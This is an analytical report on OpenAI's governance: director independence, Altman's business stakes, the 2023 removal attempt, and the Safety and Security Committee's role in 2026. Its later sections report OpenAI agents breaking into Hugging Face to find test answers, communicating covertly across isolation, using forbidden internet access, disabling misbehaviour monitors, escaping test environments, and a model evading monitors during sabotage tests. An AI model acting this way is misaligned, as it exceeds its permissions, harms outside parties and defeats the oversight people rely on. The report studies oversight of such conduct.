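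The Safety and Security Committee looks much more independent by this measure. Of its five likely members, only D'Angelo has a listed tie, so the other four could outvote him on whether to halt a release.

### Who decides whether a director is independent?

The California Attorney General's memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, which is easy to check, and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The company's board decides who meets this second requirement, so the directors judge themselves and one another. The memorandum doesn't stop Altman from taking part in that decision.

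Altman is the only manager among the company's nine directors, so the other eight are independent if the board sees no problem with their interests. OpenAI already describes every director on its structure page except Altman as independent. If every tie on Not For Private Gain's list disqualified a director, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would count as independent, two fewer than the five the company would need.

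Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this condition. Disqualifying all five of Altman's colleagues with ties seems too strict, because the ties differ a lot. BNY is a large bank that can buy AI from someone else, and Vince's career hardly depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Taylor and D'Angelo have more at stake, because their companies sell products that use OpenAI's models. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy or which directors it treats as independent and why, which would help settle the question.

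The independence rule also applies only to the company's board. The memorandum does not require a majority of the Foundation's directors to be independent, although they are supposed to control the company. Even the two Foundation-only directors could lawfully run one of OpenAI's customers. No clause bars the chief executive from the Foundation's board.

The main safeguard for people who serve on both boards is yearly training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, so a company employee helps teach the directors when to put the mission ahead of private interests. The outside lawyers may make up for this, but in a dispute a lawyer who worked only for the Foundation would be far more useful than an annual class. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the Foundation's board has such a lawyer.

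### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's partners

Altman says he has no direct stake in OpenAI. He confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI are a bigger concern.

Elon Musk's lawyers presented a list of these stakes on May 12, 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the total as more than $2 billion. The list values holdings in nine companies as of the end of 2025, according to The Law Reporters' *Altman Holds Stakes Worth Over $2B in Companies Linked to OpenAI*. It includes $1.7 billion in the fusion energy company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences,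 which develops anti-aging drugs.

Those three alone add up to about $2.6 billion. Forbes puts Altman's fortune at about $4 billion, so if both figures are roughly right, most of his wealth is in companies that do business with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI is in talks to buy power from Helion. If a contract raised Helion's value by 10%, Altman's stake would gain $170 million, even if OpenAI overpaid for the electricity.

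The report card also says that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally own shares in Cerebras, the chipmaker with the $20 billion OpenAI contract, but it doesn't say how much their shares are worth. Taylor has a conflict because Sierra is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners" while he chairs both boards that oversee OpenAI.

These deals may all have been good for OpenAI. It needs enormous amounts of electricity and computing power, so it has plenty of reasons to talk to Helion and Cerebras, and an investor as active as Altman was bound to own shares in some of its suppliers.

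Altman denies self-dealing and says he recused himself from key discussions involving his investments, according to Vocolife's *Altman's $2B Stake*, a brief digest of press coverage. Recusal can work fairly well in the boardroom, since seven company directors would remain if Altman and D'Angelo both stepped out of a vote on Cerebras. It works less well among the staff, because Altman and Brockman are the company's two most senior executives and the people negotiating with Cerebras would know that both men stood to gain from a deal.

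### Questions from Congress and the states

In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee, chaired by the Republican James Comer, opened an inquiry. Comer wrote in a letter that the committee wanted to ensure that charitable donations were not diverted to uses such as "artificially increasing the market value" of companies in which an executive or director has an interest, as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee* reports. He added that the board that removed Altman in 2023 had known little about Altman's personal investments.

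In a letter, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for documents going back to 2015 and a briefing by May 22 on how its audit committee identifies and prevents conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, including Altman. The answers could show whether anyone at OpenAI has ever refused or changed a deal because of Altman's interests, but the requests themselves are not findings.

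A group of state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, asking it to look into allegations that Altman had pressed OpenAI to invest in companies he partly owns. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* counts six signatories, all Republicans, while the *OpenAI Report Card* counts ten. They were concerned that self-dealing could hurt state pension funds and small investors, who would automatically own OpenAI stock through index funds after a listing.

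The attorneys general who wrote to the agency were therefore mainly worried about future shareholders, whereas Jennings and Bonta supervise the OpenAI Foundation, which is a charity. But if a conflict of interest led OpenAI to overpay a supplier, the Foundation would lose money along with the other shareholders, because its wealth is mostly OpenAI stock.

None of this proves that a business tie has ever changed a director's vote. D'Angelo voted to remove Altman in 2023 even though his company, Quora, had already launched Poe, which relied partly on OpenAI's models. But he may be unusual, and it would be unwise to count on five or six other directors to do the same.

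### The case for overlapping boards

OpenAI says that having the same people on both boards ensures that the mission and commercial success "advance together". There is a sensible argument for this overlap, because without staff of their own to oversee the company, Foundation directors who never attended its meetings would depend on whatever management chose to send them. Directors who approve the company's budgets and hear about its new models can more easily notice when something is wrong.

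Overlap between the boards can also make it faster to act against a chief executive. Suppose six of the eight directors who sit with Altman on both boards wanted to dismiss him. They would have a majority on each board, as well as the two-thirds of non-employee directors that the company's bylaws reportedly require. They could dismiss him in one meeting of the company's board. If the two boards had no members in common, the Foundation would first have to persuade the company's directors or remove them.

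But the argument from shared information only supports letting Foundation directors attend board meetings. As observers, Kolter and Christiano can hear what the company's directors hear without voting or taking on duties to the company. OpenAI could give more Foundation directors the same role.

The argument about speed works only when most of the directors already agree that Altman is wrong. The Foundation is most useful when they don't, because someone outside the company's board might see what its members have missed. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors currently sit on the company's board too, so if that board made a bad decision, they would be reviewing something they may have voted for.

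Critics told Bonta in May 2026 that the structure "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight", according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Christiano's appointment has since made oversight slightly more independent. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and four of them would have to leave it for Foundation-only directors to hold a majority. The Foundation could arrange this at any time, but neither state requires it.

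## What did the failed removal of Sam Altman in 2023 show?

The nonprofit's directors have tried to dismiss Altman once, in November 2023. In some ways they were better placed to do it than today's directors are. They ran the business without a second board beneath them, and the outside directors owned no part of it, according to OpenAI's (2023) announcement of his departure. Even so, they reversed their decision within five days.

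### Four votes out of six

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo. A simple majority could dismiss the chief executive, so the three outsiders needed one insider to join them.

Sutskever joined them. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records testimony he gave in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it didn't seem feasible until several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email. He testified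 that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

On November 17 the four announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job. They also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay at the company, which he quit within hours.

### From Friday to Tuesday

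GeekWire reconstructed the weekend from documents in Musk's lawsuit. The directors did not tell Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive until the night before they removed Altman. She warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was being removed.

Over the weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea but that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He said the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. On Sunday the directors refused to bring Altman back and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and his colleagues.

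On Monday nearly the whole staff threatened to leave, and Sutskever changed sides. But D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still a majority of the four remaining directors. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that they were ready to test whether employees would really quit, while investors looked for legal ways to force the directors to back down. The three still had all of their legal power, and no court had ordered them to do anything, when they agreed to Altman's return late on Tuesday night.

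The directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman came back without their board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and Altman accepted an investigation. But Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board.

### The employees and their shares

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter to the board. In the letter, excerpted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they said they might join Microsoft "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, warned that otherwise "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

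The letter also complained that the board had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever remembered Toner making a remark like this after executives argued that OpenAI couldn't survive without Altman. Her point was legally reasonable, since the directors' duties were to the mission, but it was a very bad thing to tell people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

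Employees had been about to sell some of their shares. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that a sale valuing the company at $86 billion could close as early as the next month. Best of AI's *Thrive-led OpenAI tender to continue after Altman returns* puts the sale at up to $1 billion of stock. If employees had sold all of that, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each, although other investors could sell too. According to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, the sale was back on track as soon as Altman returned.

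This makes money a plausible motive for signing, but it can't have been the only one. Some employees presumably admired Altman or thought the directors had behaved badly. Altman and Brockman may also have encouraged employees to sign. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Once most people had signed, refusing took some courage. Nobody knows how many would have carried out the threat. After his return, Altman told staff that OpenAI hadn't lost "a single employee".

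### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave much easier to believe. By Saturday evening, about 32 hours after the dismissal, its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that it could register on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million per employee, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. Employees may not have known this figure, but they wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, so they could threaten to leave without risking unemployment.

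Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Its 2019 investment agreement gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions", which included restructurings and mergers, so it could probably have blocked the Anthropic plan. Published descriptions of the veto don't mention the choice of chief executive. Microsoft's influence over Altman's return came from its money, its computers and its willingness to hire OpenAI's staff.

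Microsoft also had a say in who would oversee Altman. On November 21 he discussed possible directors by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* takes its title from one executive's reaction to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

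Altman was asking Microsoft, his largest investor, who should sit on the board that could dismiss him. GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto", which is a little strong. Nadella testified that Altman started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft proposed 13 or 14 people and the board initially chose none of them, though Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined four months later. Altman also accepted Summers after Microsoft's president called him "too risky".

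### The explanation nobody got

The directors had a 52-page memo but gave the public two sentences of reasons and no examples. Nadella couldn't get specifics from them in private either. He testified that their handling of the dismissal was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Publishing the memo might not have helped. Most of its screenshots came from Murati, who still had to work with the people they described. Sutskever admitted he hadn't checked her stories with others named in the memo because it "didn't occur" to him. He also hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal, which may explain why the directors had prepared so little to tell them.

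The directors could have changed this more easily than any of the other forces against them. They couldn't cancel the employees' shares or stop Microsoft from hiring, but they could have interviewed witnesses before removing Altman and prepared a few examples that didn't depend on Murati alone. Without examples, employees had to choose between a boss they knew and directors most of them had probably never met.

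### What did the review find?

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the dismissal. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, and Altman rejoined the board. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the report itself.

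WilmerHale found that the directors had described their reasons accurately and had acted within their "broad discretion". It also found that they had rushed, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A board is rarely obliged to dismiss a chief executive, so Altman's conduct could still have been a good reason to dismiss him.

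Taylor and Summers got their board seats through the agreement that restored Altman, which made them awkward choices to supervise the review. But Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board "inaccurate information" about OpenAI's safety processes, as Transformer reported. These accounts are compatible, because the directors could have lost trust in Altman partly over what he told them about safety, without believing that any particular product was dangerous.

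### Altman and his accusers under oath

The 2026 trial put both sides' accounts on the record. McCauley described "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati said Altman told one person one thing "and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony strengthened the case against him because Sutskever's memo had relied on her stories second-hand, and she was now telling them herself under oath.

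Altman disagreed with all of them. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) quotes his testimony: "I was not trying to deceive the board." He spoke of "misunderstandings" and called his removal an "incredible betrayal". Taylor and Summers had written in his defense in 2024 that he had been very open with them during six months of almost daily contact.

The two sides give very different accounts of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Toner and McCauley testified that they had no advance notice and found out from screenshots on social media. Altman said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that this was a "research preview" of existing technology, but he conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release. He may not have thought it was important at the time, but directors who didn't know about the launch couldn't oversee it, whether or not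 anyone meant to deceive them.

Some of the accusations against Altman have weakened. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that none was required. Sutskever's memo contained a related charge, but he testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. Toner also accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever said that he had discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it because he disliked an article in which she praised Anthropic. His account shows that Altman wasn't alone in wanting her to leave, though it doesn't show whether Altman lied.

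The trial didn't settle who was right, because the court dismissed Musk's claims as too late.

### Would it be easier or harder now?

| | November 2023 | Late 2026 | Effect on a removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Six directors, three of them employees | Eleven Foundation directors, one of them an employee; nine also govern the company | Mixed |
| Employees' shares | A sale pending at a valuation of $86 billion | A company valued at $852 billion in May | Mostly harder |
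| Outside investors | Microsoft, with up to $13 billion pledged, and venture capital firms | Microsoft (27% at closing), SoftBank and many others | Harder |
| Spending commitments | A single provider of computing power | $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $20 billion to Cerebras | Mostly harder |
| State oversight | Legal authority but no agreement | Written conditions and regular meetings | Slightly easier |
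| Safety committee | None | Can halt a release | Makes some removals unnecessary |

Directors who wanted to remove Altman would no longer need another executive to join them, because he is the only executive left on the board. Sutskever blamed the rushed process in 2023 on the board being "inexperienced" in board matters. Today's directors have more experience, and include a former general counsel and several chief executives. But removing Altman now takes more votes, apparently including those of two-thirds of the non-employee directors on the company's board. The directors also know that three of the four people who voted to dismiss him in 2023 lost their seats within a week.

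Employees now have more valuable shares to protect, and another company is less likely to compensate them for leaving. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports a valuation of $852 billion, about ten times the 2023 figure, and puts Brockman's stake alone at about $30 billion. If the cost of absorbing the staff had grown in proportion, Microsoft's $25 billion would now be almost $250 billion. This estimate is rough because the workforce and its unvested shares have changed, but it suggests that employees would protest loudly against a dismissal and find it much harder to leave together.

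The spending commitments are probably the biggest new obstacle. The three contracts in the table add up to $308 billion, while GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at a little more than $20 billion, so OpenAI needs investors to keep putting in money. The 2023 crisis threatened a $1 billion share sale, but a long crisis now could leave the company unable to pay its suppliers, and everyone who wanted Altman back would warn the directors of that risk. However, OpenAI now has several suppliers, and none of them has as much power over it as Microsoft had in 2023.

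The states' conditions help a board that has a safety reason for acting, because its members could point to the mission-only rule and the attorneys general could publicly support them. But none of the conditions in California's memorandum deals with dismissing the chief executive or protects directors who vote to do so.

The Safety and Security Committee lets directors halt a dangerous model without removing Altman. The 2023 board had no such committee, but one might not have helped much. The directors complained that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, and a committee that depends on management for information would have the same problem.

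Overall, a removal would probably be harder now, unless the directors had a documented safety reason and a successor ready.

### Was the nonprofit's control empty?

The failed removal can be read as showing that the nonprofit board's control had no practical force, because the board lawfully dismissed the chief executive, the strongest action a board can take, and then had to reverse the decision. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, described the directors responsible as out or "severely chastened". Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, concluded from their experience that self-governance can't "reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for government regulation.

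The usual reply is that the directors simply handled the removal badly. IMD's *The future is looking great for AI, less so for humanity* describes "an air of desperate amateurishness", and both WilmerHale and Sutskever found the process rushed. A more careful board would have had a successor who wanted the job, examples it could publish and some idea of how Microsoft would react.

I don't think that reply goes far enough, because most of these preparations meant telling more people. Altman sat on the board, and if he had persuaded one of the four to change sides, the vote would have been tied at three to three. Secrecy was therefore sensible, but it left the directors with no allies when the news came out. A future board would face the same dilemma, with more directors who might warn him.

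The directors did have some power. They kept Altman off the board for more than three months and obtained an investigation that he might never have accepted otherwise. But they asked employees and investors to give up a great deal over a complaint about candor that they wouldn't explain. If they had published evidence that Altman had hidden a dangerous model, some of the 747 employees who demanded his return might have refused to sign, and Microsoft might have hesitated to hire him.

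Even a well-run dismissal would have been difficult. Boards of ordinary companies usually have shareholders' support when they dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to be able to act without that support, but in 2023 it had no money, staff or computers of its own to rely on when shareholders disagreed.

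## What did the committee and the boards do in the 2026 safety incidents?

The Safety and Security Committee had its first serious test under the states' conditions in 2026. Soon after the recapitalization, its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that it dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (SecurityWeek). Fortune (2025) reported from the same interview that he thought the agreements with the states largely confirmed authority the committee already had. By that account, the committee had more than a year's practice when 2026 began.

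### The break-in at Hugging Face

Over a weekend in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were in an internal test of their hacking ability and were apparently looking for answers to it. No human had told them to attack another company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21 and said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

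About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. They stole credentials, copied private code, and gained control of some of OpenAI's own research systems.

For oversight, the decisions OpenAI's employees made before the breach matter more than how the agents got in. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. Not For Private Gain reports that on June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face.

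It isn't publicly known whether the committee heard about any of this at the time. It probably didn't hear about the message board, because OpenAI says that even the leaders who handled the July server incident didn't know about it. The committee could hardly have halted a test without being told of its dangers. If warning signs can go unreported for seven weeks, its power to halt is of little use during that time.

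OpenAI also wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on this test. These monitors read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Deciding which internal tests need monitoring is the kind of safety practice the committee is supposed to review. A single question from its members might have exposed the gap, though they may have asked and received a reassuring answer.

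### More incidents came out later

On July 28, OpenAI said it had found a few other cases in which its models used exposed credentials to enter accounts on outside services, but nothing as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. According to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged in early September that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the takeover.

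In October, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reported a failure more worrying for oversight of the company. The committee relies on management for information, and management relies partly on these monitors. If agents can switch them off, management could unknowingly give the committee wrong information.

When California sued OpenAI in November, the state counted at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped testing environments, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI is known to have described a role for the committee in only one of them, the Hugging Face break-in.

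### A record of the decisions

The table lists the main decisions after the break-in. "The company" means OpenAI announced the decision as its own without naming the person or body that made it.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who publicly took it | Stated role of the committee or a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Stricter controls on research systems | The company | The committee oversees the incident review and gets regular briefings on the controls |
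| August 7 | Pause of work on Astra, an unreleased model, that didn't meet new security rules | The company | None |
| August 18 | Announcement of a slowdown, including a two-week pause in some training | The company, with Altman commenting | None |
| August 28 | Restart of a large training run | The company | None |
| September 3 | Release of GPT-6 Astra | The company | None |
| September 9 | Appointment of Paul Christiano | The Foundation | He joins the Foundation's board and the committee |
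| September 20 to October 1 | Pause in training and evaluating the most capable models | The company | None |
| November 18 | Description of new safeguards | The company | None in press coverage |

Appointments are the only decisions from these months that a board clearly made. The two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Neither board has published a vote or a statement about any of the pauses.

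### The August slowdown

OpenAI began restricting its research soon after it discovered the break-in. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and then let projects resume one at a time. It also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. "Critical" is the top risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The public does not know whether the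 committee also heard about the delay.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. Altman spoke publicly for the company about the pause, writing that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

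The dates suggest that someone decided to stop training before OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it. Fortune notes that the framework had already committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. But OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on August 6, and the two-week pause had probably begun by August 4, because the company wrote about it in the past tense on August 18.

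Comparing the slowdown's start date with the dates of the committee's meetings would help identify who that was. OpenAI didn't answer questions about when the slowdown began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Whoever made the decision accepted security changes that OpenAI says delayed frontier research, and new monitoring that it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. That doesn't fit a management team that cares only about speed, but management also had strong reasons to look careful after the break-in. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public.

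### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating, and said its safeguards were good enough for release. The model came out on September 3, just over six weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

This was probably the hardest release decision since the recapitalization, and the evidence was mixed. OpenAI had built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In separate tests that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%.

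However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When researchers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage without being caught, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. A careful director could have concluded either that Astra was safer than the model it replaced, or that OpenAI shouldn't release its most capable model for hacking so far when that model was also harder to monitor.

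Not For Private Gain cites a report in The Information that the drop came from a technique that also made Astra smarter and cheaper to run. If that is true, OpenAI traded some safety for performance and lower costs, which is the kind of choice the mission-only rule was written for. The coalition also objected that OpenAI had promised to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level but hadn't, and so had to improvise Astra's protections.

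It is unclear who approved the release, and OpenAI's announcements of it don't identify who did. Formally, OpenAI's leadership approves safeguards and the committee oversees those decisions. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a September TechCrunch story, describes a stronger role for the committee, with the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. If that report is right, the committee must have approved Astra or at least chosen not to block it.

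TechCrunch reported in the same story that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents. OpenAI didn't respond when the site asked for his view of its approach to safety since then. Kolter has spoken publicly at other times, in a 2025 interview and in testimony in May 2026. He may have had good reasons not to discuss the incidents, such as confidentiality or the risk of lawsuits, but a short statement that the committee had reviewed Astra and was satisfied would have revealed no secrets.

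Christiano joined the committee six days after the release, so he had no vote on it. He wrote in his statement that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership were taking the risks. His opinion is somewhat more credible because he was blunt about the industry's failings. But he had only just arrived, and he didn't describe anything the committee had done.

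### The September pause and the November safeguards

OpenAI's second pause was shorter than its first but covered more of its work. After monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to EconoTimes. Its response had improved since June, when it let a hacking test continue despite suspicious activity.

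Much of that improvement came from new rules for employees. Since August, the most serious alerts have gone to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Five part-time directors couldn't react that quickly, so it makes sense for employees to have this power. But stopping all work on the most capable models for eleven days is a much bigger decision than interrupting one test, and OpenAI hasn't said who made it.

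OpenAI hasn't said who can end a pause either. In its August account of the break-in, it promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but didn't name anyone. Press coverage of the November 18 safeguards doesn't clear this up. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The committee may have asked for that delay, or managers may have decided on it.

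### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. The company reportedly described this as streamlining ahead of its stock-market listing.

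OpenAI denied the report on August 18, the day it announced the slowdown. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added this response to the article, acknowledged that OpenAI should have had a chance to comment before publication, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

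The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The Financial Times said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI's reply didn't contradict this. They disagree about whether the people who do this work still form a team. Constantin concluded that no single team "now holds the whole picture", but OpenAI could answer that Jain does. The team has probably lost its old form, as the Financial Times said, though its work probably continues, as OpenAI said.

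This matters because the committee depends on other people's risk assessments. Kolter testified in May that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that the Preparedness team was responsible for the framework, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of the trial. If separate groups now assess each danger, the committee may get several partial reports and have to combine them itself. Poor communication between teams had already contributed to the break-in, since the people who saw the message board in May didn't get word to the leaders who dealt with the server in July.

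It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI consulted the committee about the reorganization. The committee's approval right might well cover reorganizing the people who assess catastrophic risks, but OpenAI could call the change an ordinary staffing decision.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the break-in. They addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee, among others. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's norms on working with outside experts. They also said that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

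The letter gives only one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. But if Korbak and colleagues are right that employees are afraid, those employees are less likely to warn the committee, even if the dismissals were justified. The committee does not appear to have replied publicly.

### Has the committee ever stopped a release?

The committee is not known to have permanently blocked a model since 2024. The best evidence that it has changed anything is still Kolter's testimony that it formally requested delays twice, which Lopatto and Field also reported from the courtroom.

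Kolter testified on May 12, so he can't have been talking about Astra or any of the later pauses. He also said that the committee had "requested" the delays, although it has the power to require them. Managers may agree to a request because they know an order would follow, or because they don't mind waiting.

Like the committee, the Trump administration has tried to slow a release. It asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model because of security concerns, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. So when a model comes out later than planned, the committee may have had no part in the delay.

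### Who was behind the pauses?

The committee may have influenced the pauses privately. Its two formal requests for delays were not widely known until Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, so a lack of announcements doesn't prove that it did nothing in August. OpenAI said in July that the committee was getting regular briefings. According to Korbak and colleagues, Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, had been talking with board members as well as executives about how to keep AI models monitorable. This suggests that at least some directors followed safety questions in detail.

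Management more likely decided when to stop and told the committee. In July, OpenAI said it was briefing the committee on controls it was already putting in place, which sounds like informing the committee rather than asking its permission. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review of the break-in, so OpenAI was willing to mention the committee when that helped to reassure people. If the committee had ordered the August pause, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, because critics were asking whether the nonprofit was overseeing anything. This is only modest evidence, since companies routinely write "we" about decisions their boards helped to make.

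The committee has much clearer power over releases, such as Astra's, than over training. OpenAI had promised to go over the results of its review with the committee, so the members probably examined Astra before September 3. Nothing made public about the release shows whether they could have delayed it against Altman's wishes.

Management announced these pauses itself and had its own reasons for them, so even if the committee had supported every one, that wouldn't show it could impose a pause. If management can start a pause without the committee, it can probably end one without the committee too, unless someone else has to approve the restart.

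### What evidence would settle it?

Dated minutes of the committee's meetings would be the most helpful evidence of its role in the August pause. If the members discussed stopping training in late July, before managers proposed it, they probably helped to cause the pause. If the subject first appears in a briefing after training had stopped, management made the decision. Drafts might also show that the committee changed a release date or added a condition to a plan that management had written.

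A public report by the committee would be less reliable than minutes, because the committee would write it knowing how events had turned out. It would still be a great improvement if it gave dates and named the models. Not For Private Gain calls for the company's first annual report on its mission to explain how the committee learned of each incident, what it did in response, and whether OpenAI gave it more staff or money afterwards.

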